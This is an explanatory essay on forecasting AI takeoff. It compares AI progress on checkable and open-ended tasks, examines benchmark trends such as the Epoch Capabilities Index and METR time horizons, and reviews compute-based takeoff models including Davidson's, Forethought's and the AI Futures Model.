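A forum commenter, building on an idea of Gwern Branwen's, uses Jones's Hex curves to explain why AI has progressed further in mathematics and coding than in other fields. The commenter compares mathematics and coding to small boards, where agents reach perfect play with little compute, and fiction writing to a large board whose curve hasn't begun to rise. Superhuman AI in mathematics, coding and robotics could then help build the compute needed for everything else.

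This analogy helps explain why steep curves might arrive at different times and gives a sense of the possible delays. If a field's compute grew fivefold a year, it would take almost five years to supply the extra compute needed to go from a 9×9 board to a 13×13 one. But a large Hex board has the same rules as a small one, and a computer can still determine exactly who won. More compute can't provide an equally exact test of a novel's success. If fiction is hard to learn because success is hard to define, more compute may help much less than the analogy implies.

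### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When Kapoor and his colleagues asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

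METR found a similar weakness when it updated its time-horizon tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from a single point in time, so they show a gap but not whether it is growing.

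However, the division between checkable and open-ended work doesn't fully explain how well agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its own researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. A computer can test much of that software for speed and accuracy, so a clear measure of success is evidently not enough to ensure that agents do a task well.

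The weaker skill also matters more to a project that needs both. If one of these checks and one of these coding tasks must both succeed, and failures are independent, the agent completes both 20% of the time. Perfect checking would raise this only to 25%, while a 79% success rate on coding would raise it to 62%.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. This matters most for takeoff in Christiano's sense, which depends on growth in world output. AI could surpass every human expert by 2030, as Patel expects, and still take longer to produce that growth. Patel dismissed such delays in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that AI that could learn as people do would be even easier to integrate.

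### What would tell the two views apart

Another famous proof would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect AI to keep improving at mathematics, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Showing that AI is currently worse at open-ended work isn't enough either, since Patel agrees that it is. Settling the disagreement requires evidence of how AI's other abilities change as the checkable ones improve.

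For each standard of work, researchers could measure the delay between models first reaching it on checkable tasks and reaching it on comparable open-ended ones. A steady delay, even a long one, would support using mathematics as a preview of open-ended work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that when the standard is success in 80% of attempts, task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those at Google. If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which better fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues. But this is one commentator's comparison of different sets of tasks over a few months, so the trend is only weak evidence so far.

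Suppose AI agents find a training method that lowers prediction error or raises mathematics scores. To test Patel's argument more directly, developers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without, and compare them on jobs that neither had practised. If such discoveries regularly helped with those jobs, AI research would be general in the way Patel's argument requires. If they repeatedly improved only the measures the agents had been optimising, general ability would have to come from somewhere else.

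Rising scores on open-ended tests wouldn't by themselves show growing general ability, because developers can train on whatever people measure. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that go to experts for writing questions and example answers aimed at particular abilities. If a model gets better at law after practising thousands of legal tasks, that doesn't show that skill in mathematics carried over. The fairest tests would use tasks devised after training, or obscure ones like the game Earthborne Rangers, and would record the score on the first attempt separately from the improvement over the next thirty. A newer model that started higher might just have had more relevant practice. If it also improved faster on one unfamiliar task after another, that would be much better evidence of growing general ability than any single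 learning curve.

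## What trends across general-purpose models show

Language models attempt many kinds of work, so researchers can track general ability by comparing each new model with earlier ones. But a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) can separate two models only while at least one of them scores between the test's floor and ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models often reach the ceiling within months or years, so no single benchmark covers a long trend.

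### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. It gives each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is close to the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

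Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. With a slope of 1, the newer model is 2 units ahead. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 27% and the newest model 73%, which is another gap of 2 units. The newest model is therefore 4 units above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the harder benchmark.

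Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Only differences in ability matter, so Epoch AI can choose the scale freely, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the fairly steady rise of the index over time is a finding, unlike the power law for intrinsic performance, which holds by definition. A point on the index stands for a fixed change in the odds of success, but ten more points need not make a model more useful by the same amount each time.

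According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The record among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch AI fitted the 14-point line to models released up to June 2026. The line predicts 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval. It was six points above the line, which equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. AI Impacts counts a jump as even a moderate discontinuity only if it amounts to at least ten years of progress.

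Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. A small lead on the index is also weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. It can state such probabilities because it switched to a new statistical method in November, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead.

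### Time horizons

The index has no natural unit, but METR's time horizon does. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. These lengths are all human times, and the model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The formula is the same as the index's, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of estimating it from scores.

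METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. In early 2026, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. After those changes, horizons appeared to double about every four months, or grow roughly eightfold a year, among models released in 2024 and 2025. Among the 2025 models alone, they appeared to double about every three months.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their ability index predicts its time horizon fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation. Their formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the index. If models gain 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months; at 6 points a year, it would double about every nine months. These rates roughly match METR's, but the two measures aren't independent, since both draw heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

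The same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Applied to the November record of 174, it gives roughly 120 hours, or three working weeks. That figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement, and is about forty times the horizon of GPT-5, the most capable model in the list that Ho and colleagues published.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress has changed on four metrics: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar score for WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric.

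| Curve | How the score grows |
|---|---|
| Single line | By the same amount every year |
| Reasoning split | Along one line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with an optional bend | At a steady rate that may change once, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented line | Slightly faster than a line |
| Quadratic | The yearly gain rises by a fixed amount |
| Power law | The gain rises as a power of time |
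| Exponential | The yearly gain rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | The gain becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. For the index, they fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. Then they added one more model to the data and repeated the test. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To keep a burst of releases from looking like rapid progress, they also ran the tests on daily values that rise smoothly from one record to the next, and the main conclusions held.

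There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics score. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's later fit to the index, they started nearly five points ahead in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

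WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't aimed much of their recent RL at such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change. If the result is right, the acceleration was narrower than the other three metrics suggest.

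The reasoning split succeeded partly because of hindsight. The predictions were for unseen scores, but the researchers chose the split knowing, as everyone did by April 2026, that reasoning models had been important. Other analyses estimated the date of the change from the data and put it earlier. Ho and colleagues found a bend around April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. A separate fit by Epoch AI also put the change in April 2024, with the rate rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out five months later. They could still explain the change, since a bend estimated from sparse data can easily be off by a few months. But developers also began using more compute to run models, and more RL to train them, at around the same time, and the data aren't enough to separate these causes.

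### Why no growth law stands out

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI tested the curves by leaving out a data point or a short block of points, and counted a curve among the best if it performed best in at least 5% of these tests. More than one curve usually passed, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

A made-up example shows why it is hard to tell which kind of curve a trend follows. Suppose a score gains 28 points over two years, at a rate that starts at 10 points a year and then rises. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all match this description.

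| Years from start | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 72 | 81 | 93 |
| 6 | 132 | 182 | 420 |

During the first two years, the curves never differ by more than half a point, which is much less than the uncertainty in a real score. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, for example, ran from 159 to 165. But by the sixth year the forecasts are hundreds of points apart, and in the seventh the hyperbola reaches infinity. A real score can't be infinite, so a hyperbola can describe at most part of the future. A forecaster who chooses it because it fits well is still predicting an extremely sharp takeoff from data that a quadratic would fit equally well.

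More accurate scores would help, but more models from the same two years would not help much, because the curves diverge mainly after that period. The forecaster has to wait for later data or use evidence about what causes the growth.

### How this evidence differs from a learning curve

A cross-model trend and a learning curve can both rise steeply, but different things change along them.

| | Learning curve | Cross-model trend |
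|---|---|---|
| What varies | One agent's parameters, as it trains | Compute, data, algorithms, network size and the amount of thinking a model does before it answers |
| What stays fixed | Usually the task, the design and the machines | Only the method of scoring |
| How broad the tasks are | Usually one game or one type of problem | Dozens of benchmarks, weighted towards mathematics and code |
| What it says about takeoff | How quickly an agent can master a task that it can practise | How quickly the best released systems improve |

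Because the trend already includes development time, nobody has to convert days of training into years, as a forecaster must with AlphaGo Zero's curve.

However, the causes of these trends are hard to separate. Researchers can train an agent again with a different seed or half the compute, but they can't observe how 2024 would have gone without reasoning models. Ho and colleagues tried to separate two causes by comparing models of different sizes built with the same recipe. They estimated that better algorithms alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year, out of a total of 0.55. Their range was 0.1 to 0.5 units, so algorithms may account for most of the progress or only a small part. If we don't know how much each cause contributes, it is hard to extrapolate the trend past a change in one of them.

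Ngo defines takeoff as beginning at human-level general ability, so the trend covers the period before it. The time from human level to superintelligence could be much shorter than the trend implies if AI takes over AI research, or longer if the remaining skills are the difficult ones. The trend is also weak evidence about takeoff in Christiano's sense, which concerns economic output rather than benchmark scores. It is more relevant to Davidson's definition, which concerns how AI spreads across tasks, but a single average does not show that spread.

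### Uneven skills on one axis

The index's developers know that one number can't fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on an image benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1, which ranked lower overall, scored 167 for software. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress, as much as Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line.

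The problem is worse when the scale includes people. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and score close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can fit both patterns, so no point on the index can be called human level.

In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four scales. They named each scale after the benchmarks that depend on it most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. They also placed groups of people on each scale, from average adults to committees of experts. The four scales were much better than a single scale at predicting scores that had been left out of the fit.

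Its results put AI at human level in different years for different skills. On the science scale, every model since 2023 scored above all the human groups, though the tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. On long tasks, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026 and, on trend, would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but would not pass the best performers until mid-2028. If these dates are roughly right, AI will have taken at least five years to pass strong human performance across just these three scales. Readers can't see this spread from the single index or from the science scale alone.

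The dates are uncertain, however, partly because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds some progress into the results. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the crossing dates by months or years. In those runs, the best models had still not reached the average person on abstract puzzles.

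### Measurable tasks and release dates

Benchmark designers need questions that a computer can mark, and developers can use the same kind of question for RL. The three metrics that accelerated are mostly about mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Some evidence suggests that the index overstates how ready models are for ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, not even the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can therefore get a record score and still fail at a real job, but a single test can't show how quickly the gap is closing.

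Release dates are also an imperfect record of progress, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it, and the delay can vary. If Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months sooner after training than companies usually do, the model would be six points above the line even if research had not sped up. Scores can also change after release: Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra 166, then 169 by November, a difference of two and a half months of progress at the trend's rate.

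Only record-setting models count towards the trend lines, which leaves few data points. Epoch AI fitted the line for reasoning models to 13 points and the line for earlier models to 10. Any new acceleration would first appear as one or two points, and a forecaster would have to decide whether they were noise.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects acceleration. They generated artificial scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and with moderate noise the method detected the change within two to three months. But when the scores contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who had thought acceleration was 10% likely should raise that to about 23%. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look for other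 evidence, such as internal reports from AI companies, but not enough to conclude that takeoff has begun.

### How forecasts from trends have done

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

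Todd's own forecasts test trend extrapolation more directly. In March 2025, he published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and they were too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but they had reached 94% by September. The miss was this large partly because scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so a modest error about ability becomes a large error in percentage points in the middle of a benchmark's range. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which, unlike a benchmark score, has no fixed ceiling. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

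Other forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. One person published a prediction that the index would reach 169 in 2026, five points below the November record.

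Most of these forecasts were too slow, but they are not independent evidence that forecasts of AI are always too slow, because the forecasters were predicting the same few companies during the same acceleration. If that acceleration fades, people who have learned to correct for slow forecasts will overshoot. A change of trend can cause a large error. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training, extended to November 2026, gives an index of about 146, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April 2025.

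## What compute-based takeoff models add

Over its 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero became a far better Go player, but its learning procedure, chips and budget stayed the same. Nothing it learned about Go could help DeepMind improve any of them. An AI that could do research might improve all three, by finding better training methods, helping to design faster chips and earning money for larger training runs. Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on at least one of these feedback loops. Takeoff models are attempts to estimate how strong the loops would be, which nobody can determine from a learning curve or a trend across past models.

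### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published a takeoff model in 2023, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra training compute. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the compute, a training run of the same size counts double. An earlier model by Ajeya Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, those rates depend on how much research people and AI systems do.

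The model has four main steps.

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how much less it would take to train AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times less.
3. Forecast how fast effective compute will grow. More spending speeds it up, but new ideas become harder to find as research goes on.
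4. As effective compute rises, let AI take over more tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design. This makes effective compute grow faster still.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes log 10,000 / log g years. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a central forecast of about three years, which implies average growth of about 22-fold a year. The forecast put significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

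Part of that growth comes from AI's own work. If AI does 20% of the tasks in AI research and people move to the other 80%, the work gets done about 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. Davidson estimated slightly larger speed-ups, 1.3-fold at 20% and 1.8-fold at 40%. In the simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The table gives Davidson's 2023 probabilities, which assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

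| Takeoff takes less than | Main estimate | If full automation needs 100,000 times less compute | Counting only tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff is faster in the third column partly because developers would be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so they could quickly make their training runs much larger. It is slower in the last column because that column measures takeoff from an earlier point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research.

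The 10,000-fold gap is one of the least certain numbers in the model. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson calculated that making a neural network three times larger would take about ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of our cognitive tasks, the gap might be only tenfold, and takeoff would last nine months if compute grew 22-fold a year. But AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, which could widen the gap. Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and expected tasks across the economy to vary even more.

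AlphaGo Zero's success fits the argument for a large gap. Davidson lists plentiful training data and easily checked answers among the features that favour AI, and Go has both. If AI masters such tasks long before the rest, getting from 20% of tasks to all of them will take longer, however steep the learning curve for each task is.

With Davidson's original settings, the model projected full automation around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

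### When software improvements feed on themselves

AI progress could accelerate even if nobody made more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. Training a leading model takes so much compute that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. The copies could look for better software, which would let the same chips do more research.

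Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easier ideas go first. But after each doubling, the chips can do twice as much research per month. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, this is less than 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

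Suppose the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of the next four doublings | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days | about 4½ years |
| 1 | a month each | 10 months |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days | under 3 months |

With r at 3, the formula gives infinite progress after 82 days, so r must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits. Even with r at 0.7, which Forethought calls a "fizzle", software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this pace to that of current AI progress, including gains from extra hardware, but the 30-fold improvement would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

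Researchers can estimate r today by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (90% range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.6 for the amount of practice RL agents need. Forethought raised its estimate for AI as a whole to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss improvements that give AI new abilities.

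### Experiments need compute

These estimates of r come from years in which researchers had more and more compute. They needed it to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the extra compute. Each new scale of compute may also have opened up a new set of easy discoveries. If so, progress would slow sharply when compute stopped growing.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this objection to its limit. In its model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate

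dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. The number of researchers doesn't appear. If E is fixed, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last, even with a million AI researchers. An r of 3 corresponds to a β of 1/3, so each doubling would take 26% longer than the last instead of 37% less time. The paper justifies leaving out researchers as plausible, but mainly as a simplification.

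Adding researchers without adding compute may well raise research output, but less than proportionally. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers this way multiplies output by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Progress then accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. If a is 0.5, an r of 3 is enough, but Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition is not.

Forethought has several replies. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers might make fewer mistakes when designing experiments, or turn to methods that need little compute, such as better prompts. Even so, Forethought lowered its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes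 the threshold, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

The months it takes to train a new system could be another bottleneck. Forethought suggests that developers would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

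### What the AI Futures Model changed

Davidson estimated the compute needed for general AI partly from comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Model, released by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizons instead. It also splits AI research into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, the supply of compute for experiments limits the benefit of better coding, so the fastest takeoffs depend on research taste.

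The model's test for acceleration is similar to Forethought's. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles, and let β again measure how quickly research gets harder. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. With the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter.

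A β of 0.315 corresponds to an r of about 3.2, which would produce an explosion in Forethought's model. The two models differ in how much a software improvement helps research. Forethought assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce and its output. In the AI Futures Model, when only taste is improving, doubling effective compute makes each experiment only 19% more valuable.

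In the group's previous model, for its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. To make that estimate, the group looked at how long AI systems had taken to cross the human range on various measures, so the history of successive systems already influences this forecast.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it will do so in less than three. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These numbers are close to Davidson's but describe a different period. Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional,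 while Lifland's ends when AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

In this model, takeoff also tends to be slower if it starts later, because compute growth has slowed by then. Two different changes each delayed automated coding until about 2040 and produced a takeoff of a little over four years.

The start date is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Kokotajlo had written in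 December that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, for now, than evidence about the value of any parameter.

### Where a learning curve could enter

All these models need an estimate of how much more capable AI becomes when effective compute rises tenfold, which a learning curve might seem to provide. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, expresses the gain in standard deviations of human ability within a profession. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Redwood estimates that a tenfold rise adds about 1.2 standard deviations and also allows three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast. The estimate comes mainly from comparing successive language models. GPT-4, for example, beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on exams, with perhaps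 10 to 30 times as much effective compute.

Redwood also used AlphaGo Zero's learning curve to estimate how much ability rises with compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, the program rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to about 4,000. Redwood equates this gain to 1.9 standard deviations for a little less than three times the compute, or about four standard deviations per tenfold increase. It warns that this estimate is probably too steep, since Go programs as a whole took longer to cross the human range. Early snapshots of a training run are also weaker than the best program that could be trained with the same compute.

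The compute frontier could give a very different slope. On Redwood's figures, one standard deviation is about 840 Elo points. The frontier in Hex rises 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If Go's frontier were as steep, its slope would be only 0.6 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Nobody has measured Go's frontier, but a forecaster could plausibly get 0.6 or 4 from the same game, depending on which plot they used.

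In the table, takeoff begins when AI matches the best human researchers and ends when it is six standard deviations above them. The table compares steady 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, Redwood's estimate of the recent pace, with growth from software alone. In the software columns, hardware is fixed and the first doubling takes a month.

| Standard deviations per tenfold rise | Tenfold rises needed | Steady 15-fold growth | Software alone, r = 0.7 | Software alone, r = 3 |
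|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.5 years | thousands of years | 2.7 months |
| 1.2 | 5 | 4.3 years | 33 years | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 months |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 years | 10 months | 2.4 months |

With steady growth, doubling the slope halves the takeoff time. When r is 3, the slope hardly matters, because the later doublings take almost no time. When r is 0.7, it matters enormously, because every extra doubling takes longer than the one before. (Nobody would really wait 33 years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, hardware alone would supply five tenfold rises in about seven years.)

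This example treats the slope and the strength of the feedback as separate, but a more capable AI is also a better researcher. In the AI Futures Model, the slope helps determine whether progress accelerates. The model assumes that a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. On that assumption, its median value of m equals about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold rise, close to Redwood's 1.2. With the other parameters unchanged, the doublings get shorter once the slope exceeds about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold rise.

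Redwood's main estimate is below that threshold, but its range for AlphaGo Zero, 2 to 4, is entirely above it. At 4, each doubling of research speed would take only about two thirds as long as the last. Using the slope from AlphaGo Zero's learning curve would therefore change the median forecast from slowing progress to accelerating progress. The frontier slope is the better input because takeoff models depend on what better-resourced systems can do.

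### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

*When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a disagreement over AI's growing role in research. Some observers see this growing role as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker form of self-improvement than AI doing the research alone.

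Kavukcuoglu's remark also does not show that progress has accelerated. In Davidson's model, research effort has to keep growing to maintain a steady pace, because ideas get harder to find. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort while progress stays steady.

Research taste is the most important factor in the AI Futures Model, so measurements of how fast it is improving would be especially useful. If the value that AI gets from each experiment doubled every three months, it would grow about as fast as effective compute does on Redwood's estimate. That would put m close to 1, about four times the AI Futures Model's median and far above the threshold for acceleration. This growth would also weaken the objection that experiments need compute, because AI would get more out of each experiment. Even so, AI's taste could improve quickly for a long time before progress sped up, because an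 AI that chooses experiments less well than a laboratory's own researchers adds little to their choices.

In an early test, AI agents had little success at inventing a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human-designed technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A test on one technique is weak evidence of how agents would do on others, but inventing techniques is a large part of what the takeoff models assume AI will do.

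The agents also need compute. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Unless a laboratory has spare chips, running these agents leaves less compute for experiments. Forethought's calculation starts from a stage when AI labour is abundant, but at these prices that labour is not yet cheap.
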